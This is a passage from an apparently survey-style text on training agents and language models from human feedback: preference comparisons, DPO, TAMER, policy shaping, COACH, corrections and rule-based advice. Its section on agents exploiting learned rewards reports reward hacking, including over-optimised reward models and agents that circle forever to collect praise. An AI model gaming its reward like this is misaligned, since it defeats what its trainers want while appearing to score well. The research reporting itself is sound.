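| Action | A motor command | The next token, a word or part of a word |
| Trajectory | One run | One complete answer |
| Comparison | Two clips that may start anywhere | Two answers to the same prompt |

As *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) explains, these projects in practice mostly ignored the steps inside an answer and treated the whole answer as a single action that earns a single reward. This avoids working out which of several hundred tokens deserves the credit, a problem that makes reinforcement learning over long sequences unstable. It also suits the judges, who can rarely say whether the fortieth word of an answer was a good choice.

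A judge who reads a complete answer can see that a step is missing, which is often impossible in a clip lasting under two seconds. But the verdict doesn't record which step was missing. Most conversations also have several turns, so an answer that looks best by itself may lead to an unhelpful conversation. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset that compared whole multi-turn conversations.

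Training usually follows the same order as in the Atari work: the model first imitates written examples, then improves through comparisons. Developers also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If x is the prompt, y the answer, r̂ the learned reward, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model, the quantity to maximise is

r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's. When β is 0.1, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is 0.23.

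The judges can be AI systems instead of people. *SP3O*, a 2026 paper discussed below, describes them as "humans or AI systems", and in Constitutional AI a model compares answers using written principles.

### Training a policy without a reward model

The penalty also makes a shortcut possible. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised quantity is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

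r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so c(x) cancels, and the chance that a person prefers answer 1 depends only on how much more or less likely the new model makes each answer. Developers can therefore train the language model itself to predict people's choices, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. This is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

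The cancellation fails for a robot, because two clips may begin and end in different states, and the leftover terms then differ. Hejna and colleagues get around this by changing the assumption about people. In their model, a person doesn't add up the rewards in each clip but judges how far each action fell short of the best one available. The judgement then depends on the sum of the optimal advantages, A*(s, a). If the agent also earns a small bonus for keeping its actions varied, weighted by α, the best policy π* satisfies

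A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

Substituting this into the preference formula leaves only the policy. Ignoring discounting and writing L₁ and L₂ for the sums of log π(a|s) over clip 1 and clip 2, it becomes

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(αL₁) / (exp(αL₁) + exp(αL₂)).

Suppose α is 1 and each clip lasts two steps. In the smooth carry, the policy gives the two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.2. In the jerky carry, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, whose product is 0.1. The predicted chance that a person prefers the smooth carry is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. If the person prefers it, training makes the smooth actions more likely and the jerky ones less likely. DPO is the special case in which each clip has one step and both start from the same state.

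Hejna and colleagues tested this method, *contrastive preference learning*, on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two clips, it did better on five of the six tasks than a method that learns a reward first, when the agent had exact state information. When the agent had only images, the two methods did about equally well. Contrastive preference learning also trained 1.6 times as fast, with less than a quarter of the parameters. However, the simulated teacher answered according to the assumption the method makes, which favoured the method.

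The new method had mixed results when it learned from human answers. On two sets of recordings of a one-legged robot, it scored 109 and 72, against 89 and 60 for the reward-learning method. On one of two sets for a two-legged walker, it scored only 48 against 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect this happened because a single person labelled that data by following rules planned in advance. If so, the labels carried explicit knowledge in a form that didn't fit the method's model of human judgement.

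*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) also trains on clips without a reward model, but its agent keeps acting and requesting comparisons during training. Several judges compare each pair of clips, and the program uses the split in their votes to estimate the difference in return. If 40 of 50 judges choose clip 1, the estimate is ln(40/10), or 1.39. The larger this number, the more strongly training raises the probability of the actions in clip 1. The method limits how much credit any change in an action's probability can earn, which discourages large changes.

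Assmus and colleagues assume that a judge adds up the rewards in a clip and then guesses how well the agent will do afterwards. Judgments of short clips therefore depend heavily on the guess, but longer clips allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. In a test with a simulated two-legged runner, the best clip length increased with total viewing time, as their analysis predicted.

SP3O was tested on three simulated robots against three other methods that use no reward model and compare whole runs rather than clips. Judges saw the same total number of steps with SP3O as with two of the other methods, and fewer with the third. When runs were longest, SP3O beat all three methods on every robot with at least one of its clip lengths. On a swimming robot, SP3O improved as runs grew longer, while the other methods got worse.

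However, the experiments used about 4.5 million answers, compared with 700 per robot task in 2017. That total comes from 50 simulated judgements per pair over 100 rounds of training, with runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 50. The simulated judge also knew how each run had continued after the clip ended, which a person could only guess. Since none of the competing methods learned a reward model, the results don't show that doing without one is better.

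The language test used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and a program that scores text for toxicity to judge the output. SP3O compared single sentences, while the two methods it was tested against, an online version of DPO and P3O, compared whole continuations. With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O beat DPO and roughly tied with P3O. At 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than it had with the shorter continuations, while the other two did so more slowly. Toxicity is an easy case for this approach because it often shows in a single sentence, whereas an answer that omits a required step may contain no bad sentence.

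### Getting more from each answer

Another way to save labour is to have an agent learn from stored recordings, without acting. Researchers must then choose which recordings to show people. Choosing clips on which several reward models disagree gave poor results in 2017 and 2018, and PEBBLE found that it helped on a four-legged robot but not on two simpler ones.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach wastes questions on behaviour that no good policy would show. Its program trains several value functions, which estimate long-run return, and looks for the two clips whose gap in value the functions disagree about most. Suppose one function values clip 1 at 8 and clip 2 at 3, while another values them at 4 and 7. The functions favour different clips, so an answer will count against one of them. If the second function had valued the clips at 4 and −1, the two would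 still disagree about each clip's value but agree on a gap of 5, so an answer would not help decide between them.

With ten questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten robot-arm tasks, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. The best of four other methods averaged 57. On an object-sweeping task, random questions led to a score of 29, questions chosen by disagreement between reward models led to 18, and OPRIDE's questions led to 79.

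Ten answers seem very few, and on some tasks they may have contributed little to the scores. Algorithms that learn from recordings stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can do well even with a meaningless reward. On a pushing task, an agent whose reward was always zero scored 57.5, against 59.1 for OPRIDE. On a soccer task, an agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed scored 44.0, against OPRIDE's 45.4. The sweeping task is better evidence that the answers helped, since an agent with zero reward scored only 29 there.

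To avoid this problem, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, used recordings of agents that had explored without any task. Before receiving any comparisons, their system learns from the recordings where each action tends to lead in the long run. It stores this knowledge so that any task corresponds to one vector, a list of at most a few hundred numbers. Each clip also has a vector, the average over its steps. The system then only has to use the comparisons to turn the task vector towards the preferred clips and away from the rejected ones, although the full method also adjusts the stored knowledge during this step.

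With 2,000 simulated comparisons per task, the system averaged a return of 847 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, compared with 631 for the best competing method. Reducing the number of comparisons to 200 lowered performance by only about 10 per cent in a related test. On three sets of human comparisons, the system did clearly better than the competing methods on one, about the same on another and slightly worse on the third.

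In one navigation task, however, the target lay in a corner that the recorded agents had rarely visited, and the system scored 6. The warehouse robot would have the same trouble if none of its recordings included a trip to the front desk. Averaging over the steps of a clip also discards their order, so a clip of the robot fetching the badge and then entering the cold room gets the same vector as a clip of the same steps in reverse order.

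Answers that other methods throw away may be useful too. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that "can't compare" is often a sensible reply. If one carry is smooth but slow and the other fast but jerky, a person who refuses to choose shows that two aims conflict. Their model learns a separate reward for each aim, which makes the learning problem harder. They prove that with two or more aims, no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss, which would guarantee that every local minimum is a global one.

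### Asking a model instead of a person

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace the human judge. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The model received a written description of each goal and ranked three to five still images by progress towards it.

To learn from rankings, they used the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices, each made from the items that remain. If three images have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance that the judge picks the first from all three is e² / (e² + e + 1), or 0.67. The chance of then picking the second over the third is e / (e + 1), or 0.73. The chance of the whole ranking is the product, 0.49.

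| Judge and format | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ranks four images | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Model ranks five images | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Model picks from two images | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| True reward, no judge | 86% | 100% | 88% |

*Success rates from Katkuri and colleagues, averaged over five runs.*

Learning from the model worked as well as learning from the true reward on the drawer task, but far worse on the door and button tasks. With only five runs per method, the differences between rankings and pairs are mostly noise. Asking for one ranking of three images per round instead of four such rankings cut the number of requests from 728 to 182, but success on the drawer task fell to 49 per cent, and one run failed completely.

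These results also depended on a helpful set-up. The researchers made the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the view, chose the camera angles by trial and error, and avoided tasks with small visual changes. The models they tried had trouble with scenes of grasping, and a smaller open model produced no successful policy.

A judge applies the written goal to one case after another, and the agent learns from those judgments, much as agents in 2017 learned from contractors applying their instructions. It is now practical to ask the judge thousands of times. But it works from single images, so it could learn to rate an open drawer more highly, and could not tell whether a robot at the cold-room door had been to the desk.

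### When the agent exploits the learned reward

The main objection to all these methods is that a learned reward is only an estimate. An agent trained to maximise it tends to find behaviour that the estimate overrates, as happened with the frozen reward models in the Atari games.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Optimising a learned reward therefore helps up to a point and then does harm, and that point can't be detected from the learned reward alone.

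Learned rewards still cause problems in 2026. Yang, Hsu and colleagues built a version of their own system that learns a Bradley–Terry reward from the comparisons. It did worse than the version without a learned reward on all three kinds of robot. On the two-legged walker, for example, it averaged 601 against 795. They describe the problem as over-optimisation. But the rewards they plotted for two tasks had bunched towards the middle of the range, so part of the problem may be that the reward model could not distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour.

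One remedy is to keep asking people for comparisons, which made the exploitation only temporary in the Atari games. This requires judges who notice the problem and enough budget to keep asking them until training ends. It doesn't work for an agent that learns only from recordings, because the agent never produces new behaviour for people to judge.

A second reply is to limit how far the policy may move, as the KL penalty does. This keeps the agent's behaviour close to that in the reward model's training data, but the agent can still exploit the reward if the penalty is too weak, and it hardly improves if the penalty is too strong. Hejna and colleagues found that results on their robot-arm tasks were very sensitive to the strength of such a penalty.

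OPRIDE applies the same caution selectively, lowering the discount factor where its value estimates disagree most so that uncertain future rewards count for less. With randomly chosen questions, this raised the score on a bin-picking task from 32 to 72 but lowered it on a peg-insertion task from 17 to 14.

Uncertainty can instead be worth seeking while people are still answering. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the agent seek out behaviour for which its models' predictions are uncertain, because an answer there would be informative. Once the answers run out, the agent stops seeking uncertainty and follows its learned policy.

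The objection also applies to methods without a reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that many policies can fit the same finite set of comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged, so they had to add a term that favours actions in the data. SP3O collects new judgements throughout training instead of relying on old ones, but Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts it to settings where feedback is easy to get. They suggest that a learned model of people's preferences could supply some of the judgements, but then the agent would again be training against an estimate.

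## Learning from praise, criticism and correction of single actions

When a person compares two clips, the agent must work out which of perhaps 25 steps decided the answer. Someone who presses "bad" as the warehouse robot jolts its tray has already mostly identified the step responsible. Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that such feedback removes the main difficulty of reinforcement learning, finding which past actions deserve credit for a later reward. An attentive trainer can consider where an action will lead and respond almost at once.

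Learning can therefore be fast, but the designer has to decide what a press of "good" means. Researchers have treated it as a score to predict, as evidence that the action was right, or as a judgement of whether the agent is doing better than usual. The same presses can produce quite different agents under these different interpretations.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the signal the trainer would give for each action in each state. After each signal, it adjusts its prediction to reduce the error. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. It doesn't add up future praise, because the trainer has supposedly already considered the action's later effects. When the trainer gives no signal, the predictions stay the same, since the trainer may have looked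 away or left.

People need time to react, so in fast tasks a press may refer to any of several recent actions. TAMER divides the credit among them according to how long people usually take to react. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the latest action began 0.15 seconds before the press, it gets no credit. The one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

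Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where each action lasted long enough to judge by itself. By the third game, the agents averaged about 66 lines per game, while several of the algorithms they were compared with had learned nothing after 100 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. The best of the other algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. On the car task, the agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than a well-tuned agent that learned without a teacher.

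An agent can become better at a task than the people who train it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which this happened with Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a deep neural network.

### An agent that circles to collect praise

Using the presses as ordinary rewards and letting the agent maximise their sum often goes wrong because people praise more than they criticise, as Knox and Stone explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more praise than criticism, including eight whose Tetris agents could hardly play. An agent that walks in a circle is therefore likely to expect more praise than criticism along the way. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the praise ends too, so the agent gets more total reward by never reaching it.

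Discounting future rewards helps only if the discounting is heavy. With an average signal of 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than the agent expects from any route to the goal.

Knox and Stone took the signals that 19 people had given on the car task and trained new agents to maximise them. All 19 agents ended with the worst possible score when there was no discounting, and 18 did at a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five were going round in circles. However, the 19 people had been teaching agents that maximised only immediate praise, and might have taught differently otherwise. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained agents live in a small maze, each with one of five discount factors. Success fell steadily as the weight on future praise increased.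 After training, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained at least one circuit with a positive total reward.

TAMER avoids circling by ignoring future praise, but an agent that does this learns what to do in each state without learning what the goal is. If its usual route is blocked, nothing it has learned would lead it to look for another. *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that agents could successfully take future praise into account in simple tasks that continued after the goal, where reaching it no longer ended the praise. Mostly positive feedback still caused problems when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current one.

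### Policy shaping: praise as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues avoid turning praise into a reward at all. In *Policy Shaping*, "right" and "wrong" are pieces of evidence about whether an action is the best one in that state. Let C be the probability that the teacher's verdict is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" verdicts on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely as not to be right beforehand, the probability that it is right becomes

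C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If a teacher is right 80 per cent of the time and gives an action two more positive than negative verdicts, the probability that the action is correct is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. With one extra positive verdict it is 0.80, and with two extra negative verdicts it is 0.06. If the verdicts are evenly split, it is 0.5, the same as with no verdicts.

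The agent also learns from an ordinary reward, and it combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities. For example, its own experience might give driving straight on a probability of 0.7 and braking 0.3. If the teacher's verdicts give braking 0.94, and driving straight on gets 0.5 because it has no verdicts, the products are 0.35 for driving straight on and 0.28 for braking. Scaled to add up to one, these raise the chance of braking from 30 to 45 per cent. More experience or more verdicts could still shift the probabilities either way.

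Griffith and colleagues compared policy shaping with adding the teacher's verdicts to the reward, using a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is learning without a teacher and 1 is the best possible result. When the teacher judged every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while adding the verdicts to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher commented half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, policy shaping still scored higher on Frogger but slightly lower on Pac-Man.

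In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), people taught Pac-Man agents better than a simulated teacher did. The study had 26 volunteers judge recorded moves. Agents that learned with these judgements averaged 462 points on one board, compared with 444 for agents with the simulated teacher and 426 for agents with no teacher. The simulated teacher criticised every way of winning but one, while the volunteers accepted several.

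The volunteers were silent about 30 per cent of the time, so the meaning of silence matters. When the researchers told some of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, the average dropped to 447. On a second board, this instruction removed the volunteers' advantage over the simulated teacher.

The formula also treats verdicts as independent. Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again, so repeated verdicts from one person justify less confidence than the formula assigns.

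### COACH: praise relative to current behaviour

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that the feedback an action deserves doesn't depend on how the agent currently behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) dispute this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour.

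In the earlier example, braking before a corner raised the robot's expected return from 6 to 8, an advantage of 2. Once the robot brakes nine times out of ten, its expected return is 7.8, so the advantage of braking falls to 0.2. If trainers judge by advantage, they will praise braking less as the robot improves, and they may start to criticise actions they used to praise. Slowing down slightly, which gives an expected return of 7, has an advantage of +1 at first but −0.8 later.

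The update rule is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, f for the trainer's signal and α for the size of the learning step. The gradient ∇π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, criticism moves them the opposite way, and silence leaves them alone. Dividing by π(a|s) makes up for the fact that common actions get more opportunities for praise. The trainer's signal takes the place of the value estimates that such algorithms normally have to learn.

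Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time, but fatigue could also explain this. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would praise or criticize the same action depending on the learner's earlier behavior. Participants taught a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly while keeping off certain squares. In the last round, every dog took a safe detour, and the researchers compared the feedback for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had previously taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

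This is good evidence that past behaviour affects people's verdicts, but the verdicts don't match the advantage perfectly. People criticised a step that the dog took every time, even though such a step has an advantage of zero. They were probably also comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted it to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, likewise describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the policy the trainer wants.

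With COACH, one of the researchers taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only three of them and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one case, the trainer had used many quick presses to reward the robot for staying still near a ball, and TAMER added these up to a high score. When the trainer later gave a single press for the same behaviour, TAMER treated it as a lower score and reduced its prediction, so the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. The comparison was informal, and its only trainer was an expert who used techniques that COACH supports and TAMER doesn't. According to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, each algorithm's success in MacGlashan's tests with simulated feedback depended on whether the feedback matched that algorithm's assumption.

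### Corrections that name a better action

All three methods leave the agent to discover what it should have done. A correction provides at least part of that information, and Najar and Chetouani note that it also implies the original action was wrong.

An early algorithm for this is also called COACH, here short for COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. As *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) explains, the trainer indicates only whether part of an action should be larger or smaller. The program changes the policy more where past corrections have mostly been in the same direction, and less where they have alternated.

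Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) use similar remarks, such as "more to the left", in *CueLearner*. A neural network learns to predict the remark that a trainer would make about any action. The program adjusts the action accordingly and repeats the process until the network predicts that no more adjustments are needed. In a billiards task, each adjustment turned the shot by about five degrees, so a shot 15 degrees too far to the right would need about three. During training, the agent uses the adjusted actions in every second episode, which leads it to rewards that it would rarely find by itself.

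With a simulated trainer, 500 to 1,000 corrections shortened training on the billiards task by about a third. The same gain took five times as many good-or-bad verdicts. On a task in which a four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, while the alternatives took almost ten times as many verdicts or only 50 to 100 demonstrations. The researchers also gave 500 corrections themselves, in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

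People can also correct a robot by taking over its controls. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used such interventions to train π∗0.6, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot practised each task, sometimes with an operator ready to step in, and people marked each run as a success or a failure. From these marks, a second network learned to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. A program used these estimates to label each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", but always labelled the operator's actions positive. The model then learned to produce both kinds of action, each with its label. When the robot is put to work, the engineers give the model the positive label so that it produces the better kind.

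On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many successful runs per hour, and its failure rate fell by about half. It once made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains came from practice, success marks and interventions together. Amin and colleagues doubt that interventions alone would have been enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, and operators are inconsistent and can't do much to make the robot faster. Interventions mainly helped with large mistakes and finding actions the robot would not have tried.

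Labelling everything operators do as positive is risky if they are inconsistent, though *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) also does this for humanoid robots in shops. *BEE* (2026) is more selective. It uses a network to predict how a person would correct a movement and how consistent that correction would be in each dimension. If people always lower the gripper to the same height but approach from different sides, the robot must stay close to that height but can choose which side to approach from.

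### From corrected moments to a rule

BEE can infer which part of a movement matters, but a robot also has to learn when a rule applies. If a trainer sends a robot from the cold-room door back to the front desk, the robot can't tell from that one correction whether it must go there before every delivery, only when it carries vials, or only when it has no badge. The trainer has to correct it, or let it proceed, in enough different situations to rule out the wrong interpretations. Methods such as EXPAND reduce the guesswork by also asking people for reasons.

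More feedback doesn't help if the robot can't observe the condition the feedback depends on, as with the badge in a closed drawer. If the trainer praises the robot five times for entering with the hidden badge and criticises it five times for entering without one, policy shaping counts five verdicts on each side and returns a probability of 0.5 that entering is right. The robot has learned nothing, even though all ten verdicts were correct.

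Corrections can teach a robot simple rules. Schiavi and colleagues' robot at first passed obstacles on the left and right equally often. After about 500 corrections, it used the preferred side 96 per cent of the time. This is a favourable case, because the rule applies at every obstacle and the robot's sensors show where the obstacles are. Even so, at the pace of the researchers' own labelling, it would take nearly 40 minutes to teach a rule as short as "pass obstacles on the right". In one of Physical Intelligence's laundry tests, a folded shirt had to have its collar facing up. The researchers included that rule in the definition of success, so people could apply it to whole runs.

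### Who has to keep watching

The usual objection to all these methods is that someone has to watch the agent the whole time. Supervising a robot that works all day could cost more than doing the job by hand, and a trainer who looks away may miss the action that most needs feedback.

One reply is that the trainer can stop once a program has learned to give the feedback instead. The Tetris trainers left after a few games, and their agents kept playing using the learned predictions. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey describes a similar method for safety, in which a person blocks catastrophic actions during training and a classifier learns to block them instead. But such programs are only dependable in situations like those they learned from. When Schiavi and colleagues moved their simulated robot to a very different building, the learned corrections lowered its success rate from 68 to 61 per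 cent and raised collisions from 4 to 21 per cent. Perfect corrections of the same size would have raised the success rate to 93 per cent.

Another approach is to make each correction easier. People can comment on recordings afterwards, when nothing is waiting for their response. With *RoboPrompt* (2026), a person draws a rough sketch on the robot's camera image or gives a coarse direction, and the system works out the movement. Someone still has to notice that the robot needs correcting, though.

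*ESI* (2026) uses a multimodal AI model to supply the decisions and corrections while the robot works. The model can monitor the robot all day, but it would need the badge rule to send the warehouse robot back for its badge. The easiest way to ensure that it has the rule is to include the rule in its instructions.

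## Telling the agent rules and task structure in a formal language

Teaching a robot to pass obstacles on the right took about 500 corrections, though a person could have stated the rule in five words if the robot had been able to accept it. John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would accept such statements. It would store sentences in a formal language, probably a version of predicate logic, draw the immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusions that were commands. People could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", while knowing very little about how it worked or what information it already held.

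Suppose the warehouse owners enter three sentences: the tray belongs in the cold room, entering the cold room requires the badge, and the badge is at the front desk. The program could infer that it should go to the front desk first. If someone moves the badge to the loading dock, the owners only have to replace one sentence. The engineer who tried to enforce the same rule with a penalty had to recalculate the penalty when the desk moved.

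McCarthy concluded that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it", and he planned to leave learning from experience until later. He thought the learning programs of the time had no simple way to represent an idea. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by adjusting the weight it gave to each feature of a position, but no scheme then known could have discovered an abstract principle of strategy. A neural network could in theory represent any behaviour, but a small change in strategy might need a complicated change to the network.

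McCarthy also compared giving orders with describing a situation. A list of orders is faster to carry out and assumes no previous knowledge. With descriptions, people can add afterthoughts in almost any order, and the program can combine what they say with what it already knows. Later systems for giving rules to learning agents have used both orders and descriptions.

### Why people should be able to state what they know

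Sixty years later, the field mostly preferred learning from data. Subbarao Kambhampati's column in Communications of the ACM responds to Geoffrey Hinton, who had favoured letting computers learn from examples over giving them knowledge about a task. Kambhampati accepts that learning was the right approach for recognising faces and speech, because nobody can write down how they do it. But people already know the rules of many settings in which machines work, including offices, warehouses and games, because people designed those settings.

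Relearning such rules from examples is wasteful. Kambhampati compares it to joining a company and insisting on working out its standard procedures by observation instead of being told them. The column cites anecdotal evidence that companies convert written procedures into training data so that a model can learn them from examples.

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, then ask how people could convey this knowledge. People and machines can exchange raw recordings, such as images and clips, or symbols, such as words. In theory, comparing clips can convey preferences about both explicit and tacit tasks, but the researchers call it "wildly cumbersome" for explicit ones. For the four-legged robot in the 2017 experiments, for example, contractors made 700 comparisons to convey what a couple of written sentences had told them.

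Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that agents need an interface made of symbols that people understand, whatever the agents use internally. A neural network can still choose actions from pixels as long as something translates between its data and human terms. The interface has to use terms people already know, because the abstractions an agent forms for efficiency may not match any human concept. They want this interface in addition to clips and demonstrations. One of their examples, EXPAND, combines ratings with the names of relevant objects.

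The argument is strong for a rule like the one about the badge, but it depends on how much work the interface takes to build. Stating a rule takes seconds only after someone has chosen the vocabulary and taught the system to recognise each term in its data. Kambhampati and colleagues list both tasks as open problems, along with adding missing terms. They hope that many systems can share the same vocabulary, which would spread the work. Five years later, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, adopt the idea of a shared symbolic interface for their own framework, but they still describe grounding as a long-standing open challenge and say that few collaborative systems have combined symbols with neural networks.

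### Rules that recommend an action

Researchers had built learning agents that accept rules well before this. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes a system in which a person watches the agent learn and can make suggestions at any time, in a simple programming language with if–then rules and loops. According to lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000), a compiler then turns the terms in the advice into statements the agent can interpret, and the program inserts the resulting rules into the neural network that estimates how good each action is.

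A rule can become part of a network because a single unit can detect when the rule's conditions hold. Suppose a unit has two inputs, "at the cold-room door" and "no badge", each equal to 1 when true and 0 when false. If both inputs have a weight of 4 and the unit subtracts 6 from the weighted sum, the result is 2 when both are true and at most −2 otherwise. The unit therefore switches on only when both inputs are true, and a connection from it can raise the estimated value of turning back. Because the rule consists of ordinary weights, later training can change it.

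Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice given at any stage of training increased the agent's expected reward, and that further advice could increase it again.

Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, leave the rule outside the value estimates and use it to constrain them. If the state x meets the rule's condition, the preferred action p should have a higher value than another action n by at least a margin β:

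Q(x, p) − Q(x, n) ≥ β.

The constraint is soft, so the agent can violate it at a cost. After every 25 games, the program chooses new estimates that minimise

model size + C × data misfit + μ × advice misfit.

The first term favours simple formulas for the values, the second measures disagreement with the agent's experience, and the third measures how far the estimates fall short of the advice. C and μ set the weight of each kind of error.

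Suppose the rule is that a robot without a badge should value turning back from the cold room at least 1 more than entering. If the robot's experience gives turning back a value of 4 and entering a value of 5, the difference is −1 and the advice misfit is 2. The program can incur a penalty of 2μ or change the estimates and fit the data less well. The data misfit sums the errors over all the recorded examples, so experience tends to count for more as it accumulates, unless the designers change the weights.

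The researchers tested this on simulated soccer, with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. The attackers received a reward only when they scored. The advice concerned shooting:

- if the player with the ball is less than 10 units from a part of the goal,
- and the angle between that part of the goal and the goalkeeper is more than 40 degrees,
- then prefer shooting at that part of the goal to every other action.

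Players acting at random scored in about 1 per cent of games. Without advice, the agents needed about 2,000 games to reach their maximum scoring rate of around 50 per cent. Agents with the shooting rule were significantly more likely to score for about the first 1,750 games, but levelled off at the same rate. The rule was easy to ground because the researchers already described every game state to the agents as distances and angles.

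Advice that fades like this is useful for a tip about how to score, but less suitable for the badge rule, which is part of what the owners want the robot to do. If the reward never mentions the badge, the robot will find that the direct route yields more reward, and its experience will count against the rule. The owners could make μ very large, but then a mistaken rule would be just as hard to overrule.

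### Advice about order

A rule that recommends an action in a given state works for shooting, but the owners of the warehouse robot care about a sequence of events and don't mind which motor commands bring it about. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, in *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let people describe such sequences in *linear temporal logic*. Computer scientists first proposed this notation for checking that systems which run continuously behave as they should. It adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door, the advice "get the key and then go to the door" becomes

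eventually (at key, and next eventually at door).

The same pattern for the warehouse would be "eventually (fetch the badge, and next eventually enter the cold room)". But a robot that enters the cold room without the badge, goes back for it and enters again would also satisfy this formula. The owners mean "not in the cold room until the badge is fetched". In everyday speech, "badge first, then the cold room" could mean either, and a listener would guess which one the speaker meant. The owners have to choose when they use formal notation, which prevents misunderstanding but is also one reason formal rules are harder to write than they look.

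A program converts the formula into an *automaton*, a small diagram of states that records how much of the advice the agent has followed so far. The agent uses the diagram to decide where to explore. Under the standard version of its learning algorithm, R-MAX, the agent heads for the nearest action whose result it doesn't yet know. Under the modified version, it favors unknown actions that seem close to completing the next step of the advice and avoids those that seem likely to violate it. To judge what is close, it needs a rough estimate of the distance to each object. In the grid world, this estimate was the number of squares to the object, ignoring walls.

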